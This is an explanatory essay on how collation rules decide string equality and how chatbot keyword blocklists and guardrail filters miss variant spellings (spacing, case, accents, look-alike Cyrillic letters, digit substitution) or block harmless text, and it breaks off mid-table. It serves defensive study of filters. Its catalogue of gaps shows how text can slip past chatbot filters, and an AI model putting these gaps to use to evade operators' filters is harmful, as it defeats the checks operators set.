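# String equality in collation and the gaps in keyword filters for chatbots

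## What a keyword filter does, and what it means for two strings to be the same

Collation is the practice of putting text in order, as in a telephone directory, a dictionary or a list of files. The Unicode Consortium, which maintains the standard for encoding text, notes in its *Glossary of Unicode Terms* that collation usually depends on the language. A string is any run of characters, such as a word, a name or a sentence. Anyone who puts strings in order has to decide which differences between them count. Capitalization usually doesn't. Many dictionaries also ignore the space in "car park" and file it where "carpark" would go. Directories often file "St." as though it read "Saint", and by one convention the title *1776* belongs under S, for "seventeen seventy-six".

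Keyword filters raise the same problem. Companies that run chatbots, in which a language model answers typed messages, often screen those messages with a blocklist, which is a list of words, phrases or patterns that make a filter block or flag any text containing them. To find a listed word, the filter has to compare strings, and somebody has to decide which differences it should ignore. Some filters ignore none, so they find no match for "carpark" if the list has "car park", a difference a person would barely notice. Because a great many people now use chatbots, it matters in practice how much text slips through such gaps and whether the rules of collation would close them.

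### One message, two checks

*How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* describes the route of a message through a filtering service from AWS, Amazon's cloud business. The service first checks the user's prompt with all the filters that the operator has switched on, running them in parallel to save time. If any filter finds a violation, the service discards the model's work on the prompt and sends the user a message that the operator wrote in advance. If the prompt passes, the service checks the model's reply. If the reply fails, the service replaces it with another prepared message or masks the offending part. Otherwise, the user gets the reply unchanged. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service also checks both the prompt and the reply, using classifiers, which are models trained to sort text into categories such as harmful and harmless.

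*Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) separately counts four ways a message can end: the filter blocks the prompt, the model refuses, the filter blocks the reply, or the user gets an answer. The model's refusals need their own count because they can hide the filter's failure to block a harmful request. Jev is a filter that scores prompts for harmfulness. Without it, the model under test answered 349 of 520 harmful requests from a collection called AdvBench. With Jev in place, the input check blocked 517 of the 520. Jev also blocked 24 harmless prompts from a test set called XSTest. The model refused only three more, so the filter caused nearly all the needless refusals.

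A blocklist is simpler than Jev, which gives each prompt a score. AWS's *Create your guardrail* lists word filters as an option alongside classifiers, lists of denied topics and detectors for personal data. According to AWS's *Remove a specific list of words and phrases from conversations*, an operator can enter up to 10,000 items of up to three words each, and can apply each item to prompts, replies or both. The operator can also have the service report a match without blocking anything. A Chinese national standard in force since November 2025, translated in CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), also includes keywords among the methods for removing illegal material from training data. The technique is crude, but an operator can read the whole list, and nobody can inspect a classifier that way.

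### What counts as a match

Computers store text as numbers. Unicode gives each character a number, its code point: "c" is 99, "C" is 67, "é" is 233 and the ordinary space is 32. W3C's *Character Model for the World Wide Web* (2026), a draft from the main standards body for the Web, sets out the comparison of two strings in five steps:

1. Convert both strings to code points.
2. Expand any escapes, which are codes that stand in for a character.
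3. Put both strings into a standard form, if the rule calls for one.
4. Apply any further adjustments that the particular use requires.
5. Check whether the two sequences of code points are identical.

All the leniency comes before step five. If steps three and four do nothing, the comparison is an exact match, which succeeds only if two strings have the same characters in the same order.

W3C recommends exact match for the names and keywords in formal languages such as HTML, where an author can copy a name precisely and a stray match would break something. For ordinary prose, W3C's *String Searching* (2026), a draft on features like the "find" command in a browser, recommends ignoring case by default, since people often expect a match even when what they typed has different code points from the text on the page. A keyword filter also searches prose, so an operator who gives it exact match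 is using a rule better suited to formal languages.

Whether strict or lenient, a matching rule comes down to a statement of which strings count as the same. The best-behaved rules are what mathematicians call equivalence relations. Write *s* ~ *t* for "*s* counts as the same as *t*". The relation has to meet three conditions:

- **Reflexive:** *s* ~ *s*, so every string counts as the same as itself.
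- **Symmetric:** if *s* ~ *t*, then *t* ~ *s*.
- **Transitive:** if *s* ~ *t* and *t* ~ *u*, then *s* ~ *u*.

A relation that meets all three conditions divides the strings into groups, with every string in exactly one group. Under exact match, each group contains one string. Under "ignore case", the group with "cafe" also contains "Cafe", "CAFE" and thirteen other combinations of upper and lower case.

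An easy way to build such a relation is to choose a function *k* that turns each string into an agreed representative, and let *s* ~ *t* whenever *k*(*s*) = *k*(*t*). The three conditions then hold because equality already satisfies them. For "ignore case", *k* changes every capital to a small letter. Replacing a string with its representative is called folding, and it lets a computer apply a lenient rule quickly by folding both strings and comparing the results exactly. Folding also loses information, so once "CAFE" has become "cafe", the result doesn't show which of the sixteen forms the user typed.

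Some sensible matching rules are not equivalence relations because they aren't symmetric. For example, W3C recommends that a search for "cafe" should find "café", but that a search for "café" should find only the accented form, since a person who typed the accent probably meant it. This rule works well in a browser, but in a blocklist it would make what the filter catches depend on which spelling the operator entered.

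### The filter, the collation and the reader

Three relations are in play when a filter checks a message. Call them *F*, *C* and *R*.

The filter's relation, *F*, is the set of string pairs that its comparison rule treats as the same. For an exact-match filter, *F* pairs each string only with itself.

Each collation has its own relation, *C*, under which two strings are the same if neither has to come before the other. In software, this usually means that both produce the same sort key, the string or number the program uses to order them. A dictionary that ignores spaces treats "car park" and "carpark" as the same, whereas a telephone directory that sorts a space before every letter treats them as different. Software has its own standard method, the Unicode Collation Algorithm, and programs do not necessarily follow the same conventions as librarians.

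*R* is the reader's equivalence, the set of pairs of strings that a person or a language model takes to mean the same in context. Without context, *R* isn't transitive, because "St." can mean "Saint" or "Street", but "Saint" and "Street" don't mean the same thing. *R* divides strings into separate groups only once the surrounding words show which "St." is meant.

A miss is a text that contains a forbidden term in some form but passes the filter. It comes from a pair of strings that are the same under *R* but different under *F*. A false block is a harmless text that the filter stops, and it comes from a pair that are the same under *F* but not under *R*.

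The example blocklist has four harmless entries. The table shows each one beside a variant that most readers would take to mean the same, with code points in brackets.

| Entry on the list | Variant in a message | First difference | Exact match | Collation rule that joins them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| car park | carpark | 4th character: space (32), p (112) | Miss | Ignore spaces |
| café | CAFE | 1st character: c (99), C (67) | Miss | Ignore case and accents |
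| Saint Helena | St. Helena | 2nd character: a (97), t (116) | Miss | File "St." as "Saint" |
| 1776 | seventeen seventy-six | 1st character: 1 (49), s (115) | Miss | File numbers as spelled |

Exact matching treats any difference between two strings as a failure, however small. "Carpark" lacks only a space, while "seventeen seventy-six" shares no characters with "1776", yet both fail to match. The second row contains two differences, case and accent, so a filter that ignores only case still misses "CAFE". It folds the variant to "cafe", whose plain "e" (code point 101) does not match "é" (233).

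The operator could add one or two variants to the list, but a single phrase can have hundreds. "Car park" has seven letters, each of which can be a capital or a small letter, and the space can be present or absent, which makes 2⁷ × 2 = 256 strings. A filter that compared strictly and had room for 10,000 entries could hold every variant of only 39 such phrases. Folding lets one entry match all 256 strings.

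### Where false blocks come from

A lenient rule treats more strings as the same, including some that a reader would consider different. For example, a filter that ignores case and doesn't require whole words will find "car park" inside the name "Oscar Parker".

Patterns can go wrong in the same way. *Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications* (2026) describes a filter that identified sensitive numbers only by their format. It misclassified a 16-digit order reference and a 14-digit invoice number as card numbers, and a ticket number written as 123-45-6789 as an official identity number. Every false block in that test set was an error of this kind.

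Other false blocks would remain under any comparison rule. *GLiGuard* (2026) lists harmless prompts that a safety classifier flagged, including figurative or innocent uses of "charge", "punish" and "burn it down". GLiGuard is a trained model, so it can at least use the rest of the sentence. A blocklist with "charge" on it would stop any question about charging a phone battery that contained that word, and no choice of *F* could prevent this, because every equivalence relation relates a string to itself. The reader is distinguishing two uses of the same string. Similarly, in the Jev experiments, a keyword-based refusal detector counted a good answer to a question about pineapples joining political parties as a refusal.

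Readers do not always agree, either. *GLiGuard* reviewed its apparent false positives and found that a notable portion of the prompts arguably deserved the flag and that the benchmark's label was doubtful. Any measured rate of false blocks depends on whose *R* the researchers used.

It also follows from the definitions that making a filter more lenient can reduce misses but not add them, and can add false blocks but not remove them. Suppose an operator replaces *F* with a more lenient relation *F*′ that keeps every pair in *F* and adds some. Any pair that *R* joins and *F*′ separates was already separate under *F*, so the change creates no new misses. Any pair that *F* joins and *R* separates is still joined under *F*′, so the change removes no false blocks. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on which pairs it adds. Joining "CAFE" to "café" would cause almost no false blocks, while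 a rule that joined all 16-digit numbers would block many legitimate invoices.

A single accuracy score is therefore of little use to an operator. *Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications* recommends separate figures for false blocks, which may waste a reviewer's time, and misses, which let real violations through. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) tested two classifiers, Llama-Guard and ShieldGemma, in front of a language model that answered medical questions. Both blocked more than 98% of the harmful questions, but Llama-Guard also blocked 6.4% of the harmless clinical ones (64 questions), against 1.3% for ShieldGemma. Judged only by their misses, the two would have seemed equally good, but in a real service Llama-Guard would block more people with ordinary medical questions. Operators need the same two figures for a blocklist, though these results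 can't be used to estimate its error rates because they come from classifiers.

### Two claims to test

It is tempting to put the whole problem in one sentence: keyword filters miss what collation would catch. That sentence runs two claims together.

The first claim is that an exact-match filter lacks collation's equivalences. This is true by definition for a filter that compares code point by code point, as the four misses in the table illustrate. We would need evidence to know how many deployed filters work that way. A product's manual may describe the filter as "exact match" when the software ignores case, or another program may clean up the text before the filter receives it. Testing the claim therefore requires finding out what *F* is for actual products.

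The second claim is that a filter built on a collation treats the same strings as equal as the collation does, and so has the same limits. If the collation counts spaces, as a telephone directory does, the filter will still miss "carpark". If it ignores accents, the filter will treat "résumé" and "resume" as one word. This is harmless in a dictionary, where the reader sees both entries side by side and picks the right one, but it can make a filter block an innocent message. Testing this claim means comparing *C* with *R*, which requires no knowledge of what any product does today.

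Either claim could be true without the other. Deployed filters might be stricter than any dictionary, yet collation might still be a poor replacement for them. Or collation might be an excellent basis for a filter, and most vendors might already use it.

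## How collation decides that different strings are equal

A filter built on a collation is limited by which strings the collation treats as equal. Editors, directory publishers and librarians worked out most of the conventions for which strings count as equal on paper, long before the software existed, usually to save readers a second search.

Dictionary and index editors handle spaces in two ways. In letter-by-letter order they ignore them, which gives "carbon", "car park", "carpet". In word-by-word order a space comes before every letter, so "car park" and all other phrases starting with the word "car" come before "carbon". Capitals cause less disagreement, and hardly anyone files "Turkey" and "turkey" in different places.

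Filing rules for names treat more spellings as equal. Directory publishers have often filed "St." as "Saint" and "Mc" as "Mac", which helps a caller who has heard the name "McBeth" but never seen it written. American cataloguers went further and filed abbreviations and numbers as if they were spelled out, so *1776* went under S. They had to know how people say a title, and in which language. Fellini's film *8½* is *Otto e mezzo* in Italian, so it would belong under O.

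The American Library Association's *ALA filing rules* (1980), which succeeded rules of 1942 and 1968, follow a "file-as-is" principle, under which the filer goes by the characters on the card. *1776* therefore belongs with the numerals and "St. Helena" with the words that begin with "st". Hopkins (1992), a librarian at the State University of New York at Buffalo, explained on a mailing list that the older rules filled several hundred pages and divided entries into categories before alphabetizing them, with special arrangements for popes and English sovereigns. The 1980 rules take up 50 pages and order entries much more like a dictionary.

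Under the shorter rules, a visitor who looks for *1776* under S no longer finds it. Librarians had built a *C* that came close to *R*, and they gave up part of it for a rule that a filer could apply without knowing how to say the title. Practice still varied between libraries. *ALA Filing Rules for Abbreviations* (Robare, 1992) describes the periodicals at Willamette University, where titles beginning with abbreviations stood at the start of each letter. The library was considering a switch to dictionary order, partly because the existing system confused people.

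None of these conventions handles a digit that stands in for a letter, as in *Se7en*, an alternative spelling of the film title *Seven*. If a librarian files *Se7en* as written, the 7 separates it from "Seven". If the librarian spells out the number, the title becomes "Sesevenen". A librarian who wants readers to find the film under both spellings has to add a second entry by hand.

### From characters to sort keys

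*Unicode Collation Algorithm* (Whistler and Scherer, 2023), a draft for version 15.1, describes the standard method for collating Unicode text. A program that follows it turns each string into a sort key, which is a row of numbers, and compares the keys. Two strings tie when their keys are identical. The mapping from strings to keys is a function *k*, so having identical keys is an equivalence relation, whatever the settings.

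The program starts by breaking characters into their parts, because Unicode often has several ways to write the same character. The letter "é" can be one code point (233) or a plain "e" (101) followed by a combining acute accent (769), and the two look alike on screen. Such sequences are called canonically equivalent. "Å" has three forms: the letter itself (197), the angstrom sign from physics (8491), and "A" (65) with a combining ring (778). The Vietnamese letter "ự" has five, because it carries two marks and a writer can attach them in either order. The program splits off the marks and puts them in a fixed order, so all five forms of "ự" become the same string.

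This step alone makes any proper collation more lenient than exact match. Whistler and Scherer require every program that conforms to the algorithm to treat canonically equivalent strings as equal. They also describe an optional "identical" level, though they see little use for it. It appends the decomposed text to the key, so that strings tie only if they are canonically equivalent. Even this level, the strictest, treats the two ways of writing "café" as equal, while a filter that compares code points one by one treats them as different.

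Next, the program reads the decomposed string from left to right and looks up each character in a table. The table supplies a collation element, which is usually a set of three numbers, called weights, that roughly correspond to the letter, the accent and the case. Here are five entries from Whistler and Scherer, in hexadecimal notation, which uses A to F as extra digits.

| Character | Letter weight | Accent weight | Case weight |
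|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1C47 | 0020 | 0002 |
| b | 1C60 | 0020 | 0002 |
| c | 1C7A | 0020 | 0002 |
| C | 1C7A | 0020 | 0008 |
| combining grave accent | 0000 | 0021 | 0002 |

"C" and "c" have the same first two weights and differ only in the third. The grave accent has a letter weight of zero, and the program leaves zeros out of the key. A character with a weight of zero at some level is called ignorable at that level, meaning the comparison skips it there.

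To build the key, the program writes down all the letter weights, then a zero as a separator, then all the accent weights, another zero, and all the case weights. For "Cab" this gives:

1C7A 1C47 1C60 **0000** 0020 0020 0020 **0000** 0008 0002 0002

The key for "cab" is the same except that 0002 replaces 0008. Finally, the program compares the two keys from the left and stops at the first difference. Since the letters come first, an accent matters only when all the letters agree, and case matters only when the letters and accents agree. That is why "rôle" comes after "role" but before "roles".

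The user can also tell the program to stop early. Collation strength is the number of levels that go into the key. At strength 3 "role", "Role" and "rôle" are all different. At strength 2 the program drops the case weights, and "role" equals "Role". At strength 1 only the letters remain, and all three are equal. Write *s* =ₙ *t* for "*s* and *t* have the same key at strength *n*". Then

*s* =₃ *t* implies *s* =₂ *t*, which implies *s* =₁ *t*.

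Moving a filter from strength 3 to strength 1 only adds pairs of strings that it treats as equal. Lowering the strength removes the last levels first, which limits the operator's options. Strength 2 ignores case but still distinguishes accents, and no strength ignores accents while distinguishing case.

### One letter as two, two letters as one

The table doesn't always pair one character with one element. Some characters have an expansion, which is a sequence of several elements. The entry for "æ" has three:

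| Element | Letter weight | Accent weight | Case weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1C47 (as for "a") | 0020 | 0004 |
| 2 | 0000 | 0110 | 0004 |
| 3 | 1CAA (as for "e") | 0020 | 0004 |

At strength 1, collation ignores the zero, so "æ" has the same letter weights as "a" followed by "e", and "encyclopædia" equals "encyclopaedia". At strength 2, the two strings are unequal because "æ" has an extra accent weight, 0110.

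The German "ß" likewise equals "ss" at strength 1. Readers would usually treat the two spellings as equal too, but in Germany "Maße" means dimensions and "Masse" means mass, so a filter at strength 1 that lists one of these words would also block the other. Swiss writers don't use "ß" and spell both words "Masse", so the collation's result is correct for them.

In a contraction, several characters are looked up as a unit. Slovak dictionaries list "ch" as a separate letter after "h", so a Slovak collation gives the pair a single element with a letter weight of 1D19, one more than the weight of "h". The program always looks for the longest sequence that the table contains, so it finds "ch" before it considers "c". A Slovak search for "c" therefore doesn't match the beginning of "chata" (cottage), although a plain search for characters would. The default table has few contractions, because each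 one slows down every program that uses the table. Contractions for particular languages come from tailorings, which are sets of changes to the default.

### "Car park" under two settings

Spaces and punctuation also have letter weights, but very low ones. The space has 0209, far below 1C47 for "a". A separate setting controls how the program uses these weights, and Whistler and Scherer describe four choices for it. They compare the choices using variants of the word "deluge", some of which are in the last column.

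| Treatment | What happens to a space or hyphen | Resulting order |
|---|---|---|
| Non-ignorable | It keeps its weights and counts like a very early letter | de luge, de Luge, death, deluge, deLuge |
| Blanked | All its weights become zero | death, de luge = deluge, de Luge = deLuge |
| Shifted | Its first three weights become zero, and its old letter weight moves to a fourth level | death, de luge, deluge, de Luge, deLuge |
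| Shift-trimmed | As shifted, but the program cuts filler weights off the end of the key | death, deluge, de luge, deLuge, de Luge |

Non-ignorable reproduces word-by-word order. The other three are versions of letter-by-letter order that differ in how they break ties. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode 18.0.0* (2026), a preliminary summary of the changes for version 18.0, lists the shift-trimmed option as removed. Some software still offers it, such as the library documented in Free Pascal's *TUCA_VariableKind*. Removing the option doesn't weaken a filter, because trimming affects which of two strings comes first but never makes two different keys equal.

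Suppose a message contains "Carpark", and the example blocklist has the entry "car park". The table below shows the parts of both keys under two of the treatments. In the rows for letters, each letter stands for its letter weight, which is the same for capitals and small letters. The number after a multiplication sign is how many times the weight occurs in a row. FFFF is the fourth-level filler that the shifted treatment gives to everything except punctuation.

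| Treatment | Level | "car park" | "Carpark" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-ignorable | 1, letters | c a r 0209 p a r k | c a r p a r k |
| | 2, accents | 0020 × 8 | 0020 × 7 |
| | 3, case | 0002 × 8 | 0008, then 0002 × 6 |
| Shifted | 1, letters | c a r p a r k | c a r p a r k |
| | 2, accents | 0020 × 7 | 0020 × 7 |
| | 3, case | 0002 × 7 | 0008, then 0002 × 6 |
| | 4, punctuation | FFFF × 3, 0209, FFFF × 4 | FFFF × 7 |

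Under the non-ignorable treatment, the keys first differ at the fourth weight, where one has a space and the other has a "p". Lowering the strength doesn't remove this difference, because it is among the letter weights, which every strength includes. Under the shifted treatment, the strings are equal at strengths 1 and 2. At strength 3 the capital makes them differ, and at strength 4 the space would too. An operator who wants this match therefore needs the shifted treatment to ignore the space and strength 1 or 2 to ignore the capital.

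The default settings also vary. The algorithm's own default is the shifted treatment at strength 3, so "car park" equals "carpark" but not "Carpark". But a lot of software takes its settings from the Common Locale Data Repository (CLDR), the Unicode Consortium's collection of data on individual languages, where the general default is non-ignorable and all three strings are different. (CLDR also switches off the full decomposition step for most languages, on the grounds that they don't normally put several accents on one letter.) So an operator who is told only that a filter "uses Unicode collation" can't tell whether the keyword "car park" will catch "carpark".

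The default table puts most symbols in the same class as punctuation, so under the shifted treatment "☠happy" and "♡happy" are equal at the first three levels. CLDR changes the table so that symbols keep their primary weights, which makes the two strings different. Neither version suits a blocklist in every case, because a filter that skips symbols can find a word with a symbol in the middle but can't tell one symbol from another.

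### Equal in which language?

The effect of ignoring accents depends on the language. In German, "ä" is a kind of "a". In Swedish, it is a separate letter that comes after "z" and has its own letter weight, so it does not equal "a" at any strength. By contrast, Swedes traditionally sorted "v" and "w" as the same letter.

One language can also have several collations. German dictionaries sort "ü" as a variant of "u", while German telephone directories sort it as "ue". At strength 1, a dictionary collation therefore treats "Müller" as equal to "Muller", and a directory collation treats it as equal to "Mueller". People commonly use both spellings when typing the name on a keyboard without umlauts. Neither collation treats all three spellings as equal, though a German reader would recognize the name in each.

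Whistler and Scherer give two examples of what happens when a collation doesn't match the order the user expects. In one, a person looks for "Søren" between "Sorem" and "Soret" in a long list. The list is in Norwegian order, where "ø" comes after "z", so the person doesn't find the name there and assumes it is missing. In the other, a German businessman adds up his revenue in all cities from O to P. His database uses a Swedish collation and leaves out every city that begins with "Ö", so he gets a plausible but wrong total.

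A blocklist can also fail unnoticed, since nobody gets a report of the messages it didn't match. Whistler and Scherer advise sorting lists by the rules of the user's language, not the language of each string. A German expects German order even for Swedish cities. That works for a list with one reader, but a public chatbot takes messages in dozens of languages, sometimes two in one sentence, and its operator may not know which language a given message is in. The operator could run several collations and block whatever any of them matches, but this would also combine their false blocks.

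Equality can also change over time. The Unicode Consortium publishes a new version of the algorithm with each version of Unicode, and the weights in the table may change between versions. Under the *Unicode Collation Stability Policy* (Unicode Consortium, 2021), a published version never changes. Recent revisions have mostly dealt with scripts that few chatbot users write in. *Proposed Update UTS #10, Unicode Collation Algorithm* (Unicode Consortium, 2025) adjusted the weights of Tangut, a medieval script from China, and the draft of version 18.0 adds weights for two more historical scripts, Jurchen and Seal. The description of the levels is the same in the 2023 draft as in version 9.0 of *Unicode Collation Algorithm*, edited by Davis, Whistler and Scherer (2016).

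MySQL, a widely used database program, also still has a family of collations based on version 9.0 of the algorithm. In *Proposal for Unicode 17 Support* (May 2026), Kajiyama asked its developers to add a family based on Unicode 17 alongside the existing one, instead of changing the old collations in place. This is sensible because keys from different versions aren't comparable. If an operator stored a blocklist's keys under one version and computed message keys under another, entries could stop matching even their own exact spelling.

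### From sorting to searching

A filter looks for an entry anywhere inside a message, rather than comparing the two as whole strings. By the algorithm's definition, a pattern matches a stretch of text if both have the same sort key under the chosen collation and strength. At strength 1, "ß" matches "ss". If the program ignores punctuation, "abc" matches "ab-c".

Many collation rules have no effect on matching. Some French dictionaries, for example, compare accents from the end of the word, which puts "côte" before "coté" instead of after it. A program can do this by writing the accent weights into the sort key in reverse. This changes the order of the two words, but keys that differed before the reversal still differ after it.

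Ignorable characters cause a problem in searching that doesn't arise in sorting. If the hyphen is ignorable, then "abc", "-abc" and "abc-" all have the same key, so when a program finds "abc" between two hyphens, the match could include either hyphen, both or neither. This matters for a filter that masks offending words, because the match determines which characters it covers, but not for one that only blocks messages.

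The faster method depends on how often the program compares each string. Whistler and Scherer estimate that comparing two strings directly is about 5 to 10 times faster than making their sort keys and comparing those, because most strings differ early and the program can stop there. Making keys becomes worthwhile when each string is compared more than about ten times. Each blocklist entry is compared with every incoming message, which is far more often than that.

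A filter does not need to sort strings, so it can use collation folding instead of sort keys. Collation folding replaces each string with a representative string, and two strings fold to the same text exactly when their sort keys are equal. At strength 1, for example, "résumé" becomes "resume". An operator can read a list of folded strings, unlike a list of hexadecimal keys. Collation folding is broader than case folding, which only removes differences between capital and small letters. It also differs from compatibility normalisation, which replaces variant forms of characters with their plain ones.

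A folding function may be harder to obtain than it sounds. In the Unicode Consortium's *Collation folding*, a proposal under discussion in October 2023, a developer asked for one in ICU, the Consortium's code library, or at least for access to the data needed to write one. He said he had asked on the mailing list whether such a function already existed and had received no reply. A filter's author could still have compared sort keys, which give the same answers.

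Asymmetric search is a compromise between strengths in which a search for "cafe" finds "café" but a search for "café" doesn't find "cafe". A character in the pattern with the lowest accent weight, 0020, matches the same letter with any accent or none, while a character with a higher accent weight matches only the same letter with the same accent. Case works likewise, so a search for "resume" finds "Resume", "RESUME" and "résumé", but searches for "Resume" and "résumé" don't find "resume".

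How strictly a blocklist entry matches depends on how the operator types it, so an operator who knows the rule can control each entry separately, which a single strength for the whole list doesn't allow. An entry typed in unaccented lowercase letters catches nearly everything that strength 1 would. If an accent distinguishes the forbidden word from a harmless one, the operator can type the accent to restrict that entry without affecting the others.

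### What no setting joins

The table shows whether the algorithm, without extra rules, treats five pairs of strings and one pair of letters as equal. In the last three columns, "same" means the two sort keys are equal.

| Entry | Variant | CLDR's general defaults | The algorithm's defaults | Shifted, strength 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| car park | carpark | Different | Same | Same |
| café | CAFE | Different | Different | Same |
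| Saint Helena | St. Helena | Different | Different | Different |
| 1776 | seventeen seventy-six | Different | Different | Different |
| Seven | Se7en | Different | Different | Different |
| a (Latin) | а (Cyrillic) | Different | Different | Different |

An operator who switched from exact match to a collation with CLDR's general defaults would catch none of these variants. The most lenient setting would catch two. So the second claim, that a filter built on a collation has the limits of that collation, already has some practical importance. People applied by hand the collations that treat "St." as equal to "Saint" and "1776" as equal to its spoken form, and the standard software doesn't include them.

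Whistler and Scherer treat abbreviations as a matter for preprocessing, in which another program changes the text before the algorithm starts, and they place this outside the scope of their document. Their examples include changing "McBeth" to "MacBeth", changing "St." to "Street" or "Saint" depending on the context, and dropping "a" and "the" from titles. An operator could tailor the table so that "St." always has the weights of "Saint", much as an index can sort "?" as if it were spelled "question mark". But a table has only one entry for each sequence, so the filter would then treat "Baker St." as equal to "Baker Saint".

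Digits have their own letter weights, which come after those of punctuation and before those of the alphabet. Nothing in the table connects a 7 with the word "seven" or the letter "v". Under the default table, numbers sort digit by digit rather than by value, so "A-10" comes before "A-2". A program can fix this by rewriting numbers in advance, if it can recognize them, but Whistler and Scherer warn that this is complicated because languages format numbers differently.

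Look-alike letters fail to match for another reason. A letter's weight identifies it within a particular alphabet, regardless of its shape. The Latin "a" (code point 97) and the Cyrillic "а" (code point 1072) look identical in most typefaces, but their weights fall in separate ranges. They differ at level 1, so stripping accents or ignoring case doesn't make them equal. Dictionary editors want this separation because otherwise Russian words would appear among the English ones. The Unicode Consortium covers look-alikes in a separate security standard with its own data files, and a program can implement the collation algorithm correctly without using them.

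## How deployed chatbot filters compare strings

Collation software follows a published standard, so anyone can work out which strings it treats as equal, but blocklists have no such standard. An operator who wants to know a filter's *F* has to read the manual or test the product, and most makers explain in detail how to enter words but say little about how the filter compares them.

### What the makers document

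AWS describes the word filter in Amazon Bedrock as "exact match" but doesn't define the term. If the match is literal, a list containing "car park" would miss "Car park" at the start of a sentence. A case-sensitive filter would be an odd way to block competitors' names, one of the uses AWS suggests, so perhaps the software ignores case, but the instructions don't make this clear. The web console limits each entry to three words, and AWS's *GuardrailWordConfig*, a reference page for programmers, gives a maximum of 100 characters. The operator can also switch on a ready-made profanity list, which AWS keeps up to date.

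For models in its Azure cloud, Microsoft has the operator mark each entry in a keyword list as either an exact match or a regular expression, a pattern that can match many strings. A list can hold 10,000 entries of up to 1,000 characters each. Microsoft's separate screening service, Azure AI Content Safety, allows only 10,000 entries across all of an operator's lists and 128 characters per entry.

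Gemini Enterprise, Google's assistant for businesses, has two ways to match banned phrases. Google Cloud's *Configure the assistant* illustrates them with the banned phrase "Hello". A "simple string match" finds the phrase anywhere, even inside a longer word, so it rejects both "Hello world" and "Helloworld". A "word boundary" match rejects only "Hello world". Google's reference for programmers also includes an option to ignore accents, so that "cafe" would match "café". Neither page specifies whether "hello" would match "Hello". Another Google programming interface, CES, has the same choices plus regular expressions, according to Deno's *GuardrailContentFilter*.

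Open-source filters have public code and more specific manuals. LLM Guard, from the security company Protect AI, can search for banned strings anywhere or only as whole words, and has a setting for case sensitivity. Protect AI's *Ban Substrings Scanner* includes a sample list of financial companies with "ZacksTrade" and "Zacks Trade" as separate entries, so whoever wrote the list evidently didn't expect the scanner to ignore spaces.

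The sample also has a missing comma. Python, the language it is written in, joins two neighboring strings when nothing separates them, so "Chase" and "M1 Finance" become the single entry "ChaseM1 Finance". No user will ever type that, and a scanner with this list never looks for M1 Finance at all. The operator would get no warning, because an entry that can't match anything looks just like an entry that nobody has mentioned yet. The mistake does have one benefit. The sample settings ignore case and search inside words, so a working entry for "Chase" would have blocked every prompt containing "purchase". ("Citi", which is entered correctly, still blocks "cities".)

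Some smaller vendors explain their matching rules more clearly than the big ones. *Denied words*, a help page for a commercial chatbot platform, gives an example in which the listed word "crypto" matches "CRYPTO" and "crypto!" but not "Cryptography", so the filter ignores case and punctuation and looks for whole words. TrueFoundry's *Word Filtering* describes a filter that also ignores case and looks for whole words by default. Cloudera's *Content filters in Guardrails* describes a separate case-sensitivity setting for each keyword. ByteChef, which makes automation software, warns that its literal keywords don't catch typos or alternate spellings and recommends a language model for those.

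### Ten thousand terms in one pass

A program that tried every entry in a 10,000-entry list at every position in a 2,000-character message would start 20 million comparisons, so strict matching might seem necessary for speed.

In 1975, Alfred Aho and Margaret Corasick published a much faster method for searching bibliographies. The program merges the list into a tree, in which entries with the same beginning share a branch. "Car park" and "carpet", for example, separate only after "car". Each point in the tree represents the characters matched so far. Each point also has a fallback, which leads to the longest ending of those characters that is also the beginning of some entry.

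Suppose the list contains "car park" and "park ranger", and the message is "car park ranger".

1. The program reads "car park", reaches the end of the first entry and reports a match.
2. The next character is a space. No entry continues "car park" with a space, so the program follows the fallback to "park", the beginning of the second entry.
3. From there it reads the space and "ranger", reaches the end of the second entry and reports another match.

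The program never goes back to an earlier character. It makes at most twice as many moves as the message has characters, plus a little work for each match it reports. A message of 2,000 characters therefore takes at most 4,000 moves, whether the list has ten entries or 10,000.

The Aho–Corasick algorithm compares characters exactly, but if the operator first converts both the list and the message to lowercase, it finds "Car Park" in the same number of steps. So speed is no reason to make a filter case-sensitive. AWS, Microsoft and Google don't name a search algorithm in their instructions for these lists, and Protect AI attributes its scanner's speed only to "built-in functions".

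### Patterns

A regular expression describes a set of strings in a compact notation. A question mark makes the preceding item optional, square brackets mean "any one of these characters", and a vertical bar means "or". With case ignored, four patterns are enough to catch the entries on the example list and all four of their variants:

- `car[ -]?park` matches "car park", "car-park" and "carpark".
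- `caf[eé]` matches "café" and "CAFE".
- `(Saint|St\.?) Helena` matches the name with "Saint", "St." or "St".
- `1776|seventeen seventy-six` matches the number and its spoken form.

No setting of the Unicode Collation Algorithm makes the strings in either of the last two pairs equal. Patterns also let the operator match one entry loosely and the next strictly, instead of choosing one collation strength for the whole list. In Bedrock, regular expressions are separate from the word filter, and AWS's *GuardrailRegex* lists a maximum of 500 characters for each expression.

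The keyword check in NeMo Guardrails, an open-source library from NVIDIA, consists entirely of regular expressions. NVIDIA's *Regular Expression Detection Integration* recommends the pattern `api[_-]?key` to allow for separators. It matches "apikey", "api-key" and "api_key", but not "api key" with a space, which is how many people would write it in a sentence. Red Hat's *Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails*, a guide for its customers, includes the same pattern, so anyone who copies it from there will also miss "api key".

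A pattern matches only the variants its author thought of, and this one's author was probably thinking of program code. Authors can also easily overlook case. NVIDIA's check is case-sensitive by default, so a pattern for "password" misses "Password". Patterns can also block harmless messages. One of NVIDIA's samples blocks the words "hack", "exploit" and "bypass", which would stop a question about heart bypass surgery.

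Some badly written patterns are also slow to match, because Python's regular expression engine tries alternatives one after another and the number of attempts can grow exponentially with the length of the text.

### Counting edits

Some filters accept strings that are nearly the same. The usual measure is the Levenshtein distance, or edit distance, which is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one string into the other. To calculate it, let *D*(*i*, *j*) be the distance between the first *i* characters of one string and the first *j* characters of the other. If one of these pieces is empty, the distance is the length of the other piece. Otherwise *D*(*i*, *j*) is the smallest of

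- *D*(*i* − 1, *j*) + 1, for a deletion,
- *D*(*i*, *j* − 1) + 1, for an insertion,
- *D*(*i* − 1, *j* − 1) + *c*, where *c* is 0 if the last characters of the two pieces are the same and 1 if the program has to replace one.

The program fills in a grid of these values, and the last cell is the distance between the whole strings.

| Entry | Variant | Distance | A shortest series of edits |
|---|---|---|---|
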